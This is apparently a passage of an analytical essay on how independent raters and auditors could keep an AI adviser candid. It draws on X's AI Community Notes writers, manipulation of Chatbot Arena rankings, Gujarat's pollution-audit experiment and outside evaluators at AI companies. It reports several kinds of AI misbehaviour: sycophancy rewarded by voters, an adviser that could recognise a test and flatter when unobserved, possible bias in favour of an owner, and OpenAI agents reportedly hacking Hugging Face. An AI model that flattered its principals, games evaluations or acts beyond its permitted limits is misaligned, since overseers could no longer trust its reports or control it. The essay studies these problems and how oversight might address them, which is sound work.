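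Breaking news seems especially difficult. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, describes an AI system that at first called a suspicious-looking vote count anomalous, with the caveat that the data might be incomplete. It disputed the rumor only after other people's corrections appeared in its search results. An adviser may face the same problem with a new railway forecast, because the first documents it finds may all repeat the government's claim.

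None of these studies measured how often displayed AI notes are wrong. Miller and colleagues cite the 2024 vaccine study, which found that 97% of the notes it examined were entirely accurate, but those notes predate the AI writers. The Community Writer checks whether sources match a post's images or video, which may catch some errors that raters would miss. To measure how often its displayed notes are wrong, someone would have to check a random sample of them against independent evidence.

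### Bland notes and tired raters

Several of the Community Writer's stages could make its notes more alike. ClaimOpinion always chooses the draft closest to what raters liked before, and another filter checks for similarity to recent failures. Miller and colleagues describe no novelty reward like the one Li and colleagues proposed, and they do not measure how varied the notes are.

X's rules for AI writers also encourage them to choose uncontroversial subjects. An AI writer's daily limit on notes depends on its hit rate, which is its displayed notes minus those rated "not helpful", divided by all its recent notes. A writer with a 10% hit rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500. At the publication rates that Andreou and Sirivianos found, a writer with no "not helpful" notes could submit 500 notes a day if it wrote about scams, but only 31 if it wrote about elections.

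In practice, AI writers have not avoided politics. The R Street Institute found that X displayed 15.8% of their political notes, compared with 5.7% of those by humans. This gap may reflect better writing, a careful choice of easy political claims, or both. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* reports that even an accurate and neutral correction may not win raters' approval.

More encouragingly for raters' workload, the R Street Institute calculated that AI notes needed 304 ratings for each note displayed, compared with 908 for human notes. But raters' most common reason for rejecting an AI note was that it was unnecessary, and they often gave this reason for notes that had correctly fact-checked a joke. Assuming each rating takes a minute and a half, the institute estimates that contributors spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

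A second channel on X shows that human criticism can help an AI writer if enough people supply it. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises after contributors rate them and suggest changes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines 19,146 of these notes and finds that suggestions challenging a draft's main claim improved its score the most. But X displayed these notes less often than notes written only by people or only by AI, largely because too few contributors rated them.

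For the prime minister's adviser, this suggests paying a few raters to find the strongest objection to each briefing, because the adviser would probably learn less from many quick scores.

### Who controls the largest writer

AI writers' share of displayed notes has grown quickly, although the available counts cover different groups of accounts.

| Period | Writers counted | Share of displayed notes | Source |
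|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Eight AI accounts | 5–10% per day | CJR |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2–29, 2026 | The Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |

Indicator described the people behind these accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, and the R Street Institute could not identify them. Miller and colleagues later disclosed that the Community Writer operates through several accounts. Given its share in June, SpaceXAI probably ran many of the most productive accounts in May too. The source code now lists the Community Writer's accounts, so researchers can check this.

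The company therefore owns the platform, maintains the scoring code, supplies the model and runs the largest writer. It also trained ClaimOpinion, whose check every AI writer must pass before contributors see its notes. A new writer submits 50 trial notes. At least 30% of them must score above the 20th percentile of displayed notes, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th. Of the 65 accounts that began the process by June 2026, only five failed this check, while 13 never submitted enough trial notes and 15 passed but published nothing.

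Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer has no private channel. It gets its posts through the public interface and faces the same entry test and daily limits as other AI writers. The same open formula, applied to human ratings, determines whether X displays its notes. Keith Coleman, who runs the program, told Indicator that "people clearly value notes from AI writers".

This reply is persuasive about the notes that X displays. If SpaceXAI trained Grok to write propaganda, contributors on the other side could reject it, and outsiders could rerun the scoring to confirm the result. The reply is less persuasive about training because, as Miller and colleagues mention, X prohibits using its interfaces or content to train foundation or frontier models. The prohibition may not cover the ratings that X publishes separately, but outside developers might still hesitate to build their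 own CN Grok.

Human raters also cannot correct an omission. If the company's filters drop a post, contributors never receive an AI draft to approve. They can write a note themselves, and many do. Among posts with a displayed note in June, 30% had no proposed AI note, and the R Street Institute found no clear fall in the number of human notes through March. However, 42% had no proposed human note. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people were satisfied with what the AI had written, although some contributors may never have seen the post. The prime minister's adviser would have no such volunteers, so nobody would fill the gaps unless the developer also commissioned briefings from someone else.

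### Would it correct its owner?

Most people the Community Writer corrects cannot retrain it or shut it down, so its success is weak evidence that a bridging signal produces candor toward a principal. Musk is the exception. Social Media Today's *X Tests Collaborative AI-Powered Community Notes* reports that he has described efforts to make Grok "less woke" and that Grok has given false information about him. Given these facts and his complaint about Community Notes, it is reasonable to ask whether the trained model corrects him as readily as it corrects others, but Miller and colleagues do not report that comparison.

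To check whether the system treats Musk's posts differently, testers could give it several hundred misleading claims, presenting each one once under his name and once under the name of someone with a similar following. The claims should be new, since both Groks can search X and might otherwise discover who really wrote a post. Testers would record how often each stage lets a correction through. Counting the notes on Musk's posts would not be enough, because he posts about unusual subjects to an enormous audience and his supporters may vote down accurate notes.

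If the system normally corrects 40% of such claims, detecting a fall to 30% would take about 350 claims under each name (for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection). Using the same claims under both names could reduce that number. Outsiders could run some stages with the published code and prompts, but they would probably need SpaceXAI to give them access to CN Grok.

The testers should give the same claims to Grok 4.20 and to another company's model. If both Groks were lenient toward Musk and the other model was not, the bias would probably come from Grok's general training. If only CN Grok was lenient, the extra training on Community Notes data would be the more likely cause.

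Such a bias could develop without any instruction from Musk. The first filter predicts whether a new note will succeed, using an author's number of followers and record of earlier notes. Chuai and colleagues found that notes on posts from popular accounts disappear more often, so a filter trained on past results could learn to reject notes on powerful people's posts. The system would then correct Musk less, even though its ratings came from thousands of independent contributors.

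The developer of the prime minister's adviser could run a small version of this test before every update. It would give the adviser the same railway forecast many times, attributing it to the prime minister in half the trials and to the leader of the opposition in the rest. Someone outside the prime minister's office should choose the forecasts, because an adviser that learned to recognize the test could pass it and still flatter the prime minister the rest of the time.

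## Chatbot Arena: public votes that AI developers compete for

A prime minister can influence a panel of forty people much more easily than millions of strangers, so a developer might let the public judge its adviser. Chatbot Arena is the best-known site where the public judges AI models, and developers compete to lead its ranking. The research group LMSYS first ran the site, which was later renamed LMArena and now belongs to a company called Arena. Arena (2026) reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

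*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a question, and the site sends it to two models. Their answers appear side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only afterward, which makes it hard to favor a brand. Developers don't choose the voters or the opposing models.

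Suppose the prime minister's office buys the AI adviser that ranks highest on Arena. The office is then using the public's votes as its signal of candor. Whether this works depends on who can distort the ranking and on what voters reward.

### From votes to a ranking

If Arena ranked models by their share of wins, a model could rise by meeting weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, the same one that turned raters' choices into rewards in the first section. Here each model has a single rating R, and the usual scale for such ratings gives

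P(model *i* beats model *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

A model rated 1250 should beat one rated 1200 in 57% of votes, and a 100-point lead makes it 64%. The ratings are the ones that best fit all the recorded votes. Two models can be compared even if they have never been paired, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Every rating includes some luck. After about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of roughly 10 points. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model.

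### Publishing the best of many tests

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. Several of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They found that developers could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

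Private testing can inflate a score even if every vote is honest. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and each version's score has a standard error of 10 points. Some will score too high by chance and others too low, and the developer publishes the highest score. The highest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the published score will be about 15 points too high on average.

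| Equally good versions tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

A model with a 15-point lead over another wins only 52% of votes between them, but many models have similar ratings. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

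Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within the expected margin of error. This is correct, but a developer who can pick the higher score benefits from that margin. Arena objected more convincingly that the gain in the study's simulations depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. The paper also reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

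New votes correct for luck, but not for a developer's choice of the version that voters like best. If Arena combined 2,000 new votes with the original 1,200, the 15-point error would fall to about 6 points, and counting only the new votes would remove it. But suppose the ten versions really differ in popularity, with a standard deviation of 30 points. The winner's first score will then be about 49 points above the average version's. About 5 of those points are luck, and the other 44 will remain however many new votes are added.

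Arena's operators see this as a benefit. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". For an adviser, optimizing for those preferences is positive only if voters prefer candid answers.

### Learning from the voters

Developers also receive data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those whose internal parameters anyone can download) had received a combined 29.7%. Arena objected that the study put open models at 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The study's separate figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models count as open. The dispute doesn't affect OpenAI's and Google's large shares.

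To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of it. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. With no Arena data, the model beat a Llama model of similar size 23.5% of the time. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7% of the time, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 65.9% with 70%. The model had apparently become better at answering Arena-style questions without becoming more knowledgeable.

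Arena pointed out that another AI model, not human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how far the data would raise a model's rating on the site. But about 7% of the questions that Cohere received through the site in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so training on old data probably helps a model win new votes.

Arena has changed some of its practices since the study. Under the rules in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. Arena also lists its retired models, which responds to the study's finding that 205 models had nearly stopped appearing, although only 47 were officially listed as retired. Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data, and its *Leaderboard Changelog*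 recorded updates through late October 2026.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. The 2026 rules include neither change. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Arena also gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

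### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model. A version labeled "experimental" took second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed this was the released version, but users soon noticed that the public model didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had done so well.

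The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions and that Meta had labeled the model as experimental.

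The site then tested the public version. By April 11, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AIChief's *Meta's Maverick AI model ranks lower in chat benchmark* (2025), which relays a TechCrunch report. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the public model 15th of 101 on a broad capability index at its release. So the public model was fairly capable, but voters liked the customized version far more.

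Meta could get this result without influencing any voters, just by learning what they liked and submitting a model that supplied it. The published accounts don't establish whether the experimental version was less accurate or agreed more often with users' mistakes, so the episode is better evidence about style than about flattery. Arena's rules now require a developer that offers early public access to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. This prevents a mismatch, but a developer could still customize a model for voters and then release that same model to everyone.

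### How many false votes it would take

Someone could also try to manipulate the voting. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that an attacker could often identify which model had written an answer, and so vote for a favorite even though the names were hidden. They simulated attacks using 1.7 million real votes.

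Moving a highly ranked model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. Lifting the fifth-ranked model to first took about 3,100 votes, and lifting the lowest-ranked model in the study by four places took 381. Because an attacker had to wait for the right model to appear, the climb from fifth to first required 206,000 visits to the voting page, which would give the site's operators many chances to detect the attack. The site already used bot detection and limits on activity, and its operators worked with the researchers to add logins and further checks. At the time, the operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

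In simulations with about 100,000 votes, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that false votes amounting to less than 2% of the total could raise many models by two or three places. The number of false votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the total, which makes this kind of attack harder on larger rankings. For the site's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be more than 100,000 votes.

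Fleisig and colleagues also raised models by up to 15 places without any dishonest votes, by adding questions in a language that the favored model handled unusually well. Similarly, if the prime minister's office prefers an adviser that writes good speeches but analyzes budgets badly, it could send raters mostly speeches. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping questions and giving each group equal weight, although someone would then have to define the groups.

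### Why a large crowd can still reward flattery

Even with honest votes and one submission per developer, Arena would have a problem as a source of candor. It has an enormous number of voters, but only the visitor who asked a question judges the answers to it. As with the prime minister's morning scores, that visitor has a reason to prefer agreement.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* measured this in 12,759 Arena comparisons in which the user had made a claim. An AI grader rated how far each answer supported the claim. The two answers were equally agreeable in 51.8% of cases. Voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. Some agreement was appropriate, but the gap was 23.4 points for mistaken claims about moral and personal matters. It was also larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they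 were low (7.8).

A gap of 23.4 points means that when one answer was more agreeable than the other, voters chose it at least 62% of the time. Suppose that voters do the same with mistaken claims about railways, which the study did not test separately. Suppose also that half of the site's visitors wrongly believe the railway will pay for itself, and half know it won't. Every visitor tells two models what they believe: a candid model that always gives the correct answer, and a flattering model that agrees with whoever is asking.

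When the visitor is right, both models give the same answer and each wins half the votes. When the visitor is wrong, the flattering model wins 62%. Overall it wins 56% of the votes, which puts it 42 rating points ahead. Collecting ten million more votes would only make the estimate of that lead more precise. The visitors hold opposite beliefs, so their mistakes about the railway partly cancel, but they all reward a model for agreeing with them.

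Now suppose that the site shows each conversation to someone else, who prefers whichever answer matches their own belief, again 62% of the time.

| Who votes | Share of raters who believe the railway will pay for itself | Flattering model's share of votes | Flattering model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who asked | Everyone who gets a flattering error | 56% | 42 points |
| Another visitor chosen at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
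| A well-informed panel | 25% | 47% | −21 points |
| A badly informed panel | 75% | 53% | 21 points |

The people who asked the questions are the worst possible judges of these two models. The models differ only when the person asking is mistaken, so the person judging always holds the mistaken belief. An outside panel would do equally badly only if all its members held that belief too. Having each visitor judge a stranger's conversation would remove the advantage of flattery and require no extra voters. To reward candor, though, the raters must also be better informed than the people who asked.

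Direct evidence for this comparison is limited. *From Preference Data to Personalization* also examined Community Alignment, a collection of judgments from people in five countries, designed to capture diverse values. The gap there was only 1.5 points overall, and on mistaken moral and personal claims raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. But the collections differ in their questions, answers and instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of judging one's own conversation. In a third collection, paid workers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves, and the overall gap was 10.6 points, slightly larger than Arena's. If imagining oneself as the user is enough to produce the bias, the developer should ask outside raters whether the advice is correct and complete, not whether they would have liked to receive it.

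### What style correction can and cannot remove

Arena has tried to separate the quality of an answer from its presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry calculation. For length, the equation is in effect

log-odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + *c* × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

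The computer estimates *c* and the models' strengths together from the votes. If *c* were 1, a 600-word answer would beat a 400-word answer from an equally strong model 55% of the time. The correction attributes that advantage to length and leaves it out of the model's rating.

Length mattered more than headings, lists or bold type. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. In a similar French arena, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that correcting for formatting significantly changed the ratings of 87 of 116 models, although the overall order stayed much the same.

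Votes also varied with tone. Arena's analysis of sentiment control used an AI model to label the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Adding tone and emoji to the style correction lowered the ranks of the experimental Llama 4 and Grok 3. These results don't prove that tone caused the differences in votes, because cheerful answers may also have been better in other ways.

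Style correction would help a plain adviser compete with an effusive one, but it wouldn't detect a flattering conclusion. Arena told its tone classifier to ignore the user's messages, so the classifier couldn't tell whether an answer agreed with the user. "Your forecast is sound" would count as neutral even if the forecast was badly wrong. The correction could also work against candor, since an answer that explains why fares will fall short may need to be longer than one that agrees.

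### When the raters know too little

Someone other than the recipient should therefore rate the advice, no matter how many raters there are. But outsiders may not know enough to recognize good advice, as in the last row of the voting table.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested how well outsiders judge responses to common misconceptions. Five crowd workers compared each pair of responses, one that agreed with the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The researchers concluded that feedback from non-experts might not be enough to eliminate sycophancy. A railway forecast is probably one of the harder cases, because an outsider can't check it from general knowledge.

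Expert raters would reduce this problem, but even a transport economist may not know about the foreign investor's confidential offer to the prime minister. If briefings that relied on such facts repeatedly received low scores, the adviser would learn to ignore confidential information whenever it supports the prime minister's view.

The prime minister could tell the raters about the offer but let them alone score the briefing. They would still need a way to verify what they were told, since a prime minister who wanted a flattering adviser could make up an offer.

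## Auditors chosen and paid by someone else: Gujarat's factories and AI companies

The prime minister could hire professional auditors to verify the investor's offer. They would have the access and expertise that a public crowd lacks. But if the prime minister's office picks and pays them, auditors who want another contract have a reason to approve whatever the office tells them. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2009, a randomized experiment ended this arrangement for about half of the factories in two industrial regions.

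### How a factory could buy a good report

*Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the yearly environmental audits that the High Court of Gujarat introduced in 1996 for factories with a high potential to pollute. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The firm visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's air emissions and wastewater, and sent its report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

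Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. Despite these safeguards, a factory could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in business. Factories in the usual system paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, although the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors were probably making up some of their readings. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

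### The experiment

The study covered all 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire private auditors. For 2009 and 2010, 233 of them entered a new system and 240 stayed in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool of research money paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
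3. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories themselves rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
4. In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely the readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

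Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let Duflo and colleagues compare reported and measured pollution under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the legal limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
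| Gap between reported and measured compliance, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, while the rechecks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance across all pollutants. Some misreporting continued, as auditors still reported far more dust readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the rechecks found.

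Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come only from more honest firms joining, which is encouraging for anyone who has to recruit evaluators from an imperfect profession.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. It was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a measure of how widely the readings normally vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Several very dirty factories in the old system strongly influenced the average, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the overall effect to 0.11.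 *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, reports a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants", which makes the result for air sound firmer than it is.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a factory was only slightly over. A candor signal may likewise have an effect only where a bad score has consequences.

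*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to a funder, gives preliminary results from a parallel experiment that doubled government inspections at randomly chosen factories from about two to four a year. The regulator cited these factories for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. Doubling the number of people who rate a briefing might achieve as little if the developer barely uses their ratings.

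### What the experiment cannot separate

The new system combined randomly assigned auditors, central payment and rechecks, so the experiment didn't measure how much each would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each part separately. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. If nobody rechecks the readings, an auditor can keep the higher fee and take a bribe as well. If factories still choose their auditors, the threat of rechecks has to outweigh the business that auditors gain by being lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor who is paid less than the laboratory tests cost will probably skip them.

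There is some separate evidence on the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system when the bonus began. Every auditor in the new system became eligible at once, so another change at the start of 2010 could explain part of the jump, but the researchers don't identify one. The evidence on rechecks is weaker. When the colleges began their surprise visits in the old system, audit firms that had recently had a reading rechecked became more accurate there, perhaps because they realized it could happen again.

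Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the result. A firm that worked in both systems had the extra income whichever factory it was visiting, but it reported more truthfully only in the new system.

The size of the improvement also depends on how bad the old system was, so the same reform would help less where auditors already report honestly most of the time.

### Whether the reform lasted

Gujarat kept at least part of the reform. J-PAL reports that the regulator issued new rules in 2015 and introduced statewide software that assigns auditors at random, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a given factory. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programs, confirms that the regulator adopted random assignment and a fee fixed in advance.

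According to J-PAL's account, last updated in September 2022, factories pay this fixed fee. The account doesn't mention rechecks or accuracy bonuses in the permanent system, and it gives no figures for audit accuracy since 2015. If the regulator dropped the rechecks, then by the researchers' reasoning some factories have probably gone back to buying good reports, this time from auditors they didn't choose. Keeping the rechecks might not have been enough either. Duflo and colleagues warned that their results covered only two years and that the recheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

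### A random auditor for every briefing

A similar system for the prime minister's adviser would start with a pool of qualified evaluators, such as university economists, retired auditors and research institutes. After the adviser drafted a briefing, software would pick one evaluator at random to score the draft. Parliament would pay the evaluator a fixed fee from a central fund. A second evaluator would recheck one briefing in five.

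Suppose 18 of the pool's 20 members would score the candid draft one point above the flattering draft, and the other two would score it one point below. If the prime minister's office chooses the evaluator, it can always send the briefing to one of those two. With the training formula from the first section and β = 1, flattery then rises from 30% of drafts to 54%. If software chooses, the candid draft leads by 0.8 points on average and flattery falls to 16%, close to the 14% that an entirely honest pool would produce. The same evaluator should score all the drafts of a briefing, since otherwise a candid draft might lose only because a stricter person read it.

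Random assignment also gives evaluators less reason to be lenient, because approving a flattering briefing no longer helps them get the next assignment. But the prime minister's office could still influence who is in the pool. If the office issues the security clearances that evaluators need, it can delay clearances for its critics.

Some factories also avoided scrutiny by filing no report. In both systems, roughly 30% submitted no audit in a given year, and many went unpunished. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the non-filers in the old system included especially dirty factories. A prime minister could likewise exempt the most awkward briefings from evaluation by calling them too secret to share. The software should therefore record every briefing the adviser writes, including those that no evaluator sees, so that Parliament can at least count the exemptions.

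Factories also knew in advance when the auditor would visit and could run their filters that day. Similarly, an adviser that could tell which briefings would be scored might be candid only in those. Choosing the evaluator at random after the adviser has finished writing prevents this, as long as the adviser can't guess which briefings won't be scored.

The biggest difference may be who has power over the party being evaluated. Gujarat's factories sued to abolish the audits and lost. The court and the regulator had power over the factories and some reason to want accurate readings. A prime minister with a parliamentary majority, however, could vote to end the central fund.

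### Rechecking advice

A pollution reading is easy to recheck because a second team can put the same instrument in the same chimney a few days later. A claim that the railway will pay for itself within ten years is much harder to check because the result may not be known until the ten years are up, and that delay weakens the incentive to report honestly.

Suppose that approving a flattering briefing would earn an evaluator favors worth £10,000, and that getting caught would cost £100,000 in lost future work. If one briefing in five is rechecked, the expected cost of dishonesty is £20,000, which is enough to deter it. If the evaluator discounts future losses by 10% a year, the deterrent shrinks as follows.

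| Claim in the briefing | Time until a recheck is possible | Expected cost of approving a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry's forecast says fares will cover half the cost | A few days | £20,000 |
| Construction will stay within budget this year | 1 year | £18,000 |
| Passenger numbers will reach the target | 5 years | £11,800 |
| The railway will pay for itself | 10 years | £7,000 |

For the last claim, dishonesty is the better strategy. Even this is optimistic, since ten years later the evaluator may have retired and the prime minister will probably have left office.

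A candor signal can avoid much of the delay because it measures how closely advice follows the evidence available at the time, which the rechecker can assess before the trains run. On the day of the briefing, the national archive could seal a copy of the ministry's files, and the rechecker could open it a week later to see whether the briefing reported the fares finding. The prime minister could deposit the foreign investor's offer in the same archive, and the rechecker could ask the investor whether it was real. The problem with letting the prime minister brief the raters was that the prime minister could invent an offer, and this check would make that risky.

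The people who write the sealed files would come under pressure. Transport ministry officials who know that the adviser will be judged against their forecast may face demands to make the forecast more optimistic. Two honest rechecks of the same files can also differ, because people disagree about how much weight a forecast deserves.

Later events are still useful for judging the adviser when there are enough of them. If the adviser gives 80% odds to each of 40 independent claims, about 32 should come true, give or take two or three. If only 24 do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A single disappointing railway would show very little, because an unexpected recession can spoil a good forecast. The same recession could also spoil several of a government's projects, so their outcomes aren't fully independent.

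### Outside evaluators at AI companies

AI companies have also begun to admit outside evaluators. These evaluators assess how dangerous a model is and how well the company's precautions work, not whether the model's advice is candid. But an AI company wants a favorable report as much as a polluting factory does, so here too it matters who selects the evaluators, pays them, grants them access and decides what they can publish.

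An early test came after AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. On August 26, OpenAI published its findings, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organizations that had worked together, published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

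Their report opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. This is useful because readers can see where the company changed the text. But the statement covers only redactions, and the investigators could not vouch for material that OpenAI never showed them.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would let investigators run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR also wants experiments that remove parts of the training data to find out what caused the behavior. Three people are very unlikely to finish all this in six days.

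Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo is an evaluator that was preparing to do embedded work, so it stood to gain from this conclusion. The argument still applies to the prime minister's adviser, because an evaluator who reads only finished briefings cannot tell whether the developer gives the independent scores any weight in training.

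### The commitments of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed independent evaluators in the company with access similar to an employee's. Later that month, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which asks companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. The accord is voluntary, and the quoted words would allow a company to choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

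Anthropic has published the most detail about its arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that METR had begun work inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with employee-like access and similar rights to publish.

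| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor in Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | The auditor, who must file with the regulator |
| Auditor in Gujarat's experiment | A random draw | A central pool | The auditor, who must file with the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Probably METR | METR, subject to redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture, with more limited rights than METR |

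A third evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterward. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it makes SecureBio's next opportunity depend on the company it is reviewing.

On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible partners with valuable projects, but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because they do not provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the stronger promise of September 12. Mowshowitz hopes this first phase will lead to wider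 access.

### Selection and payment

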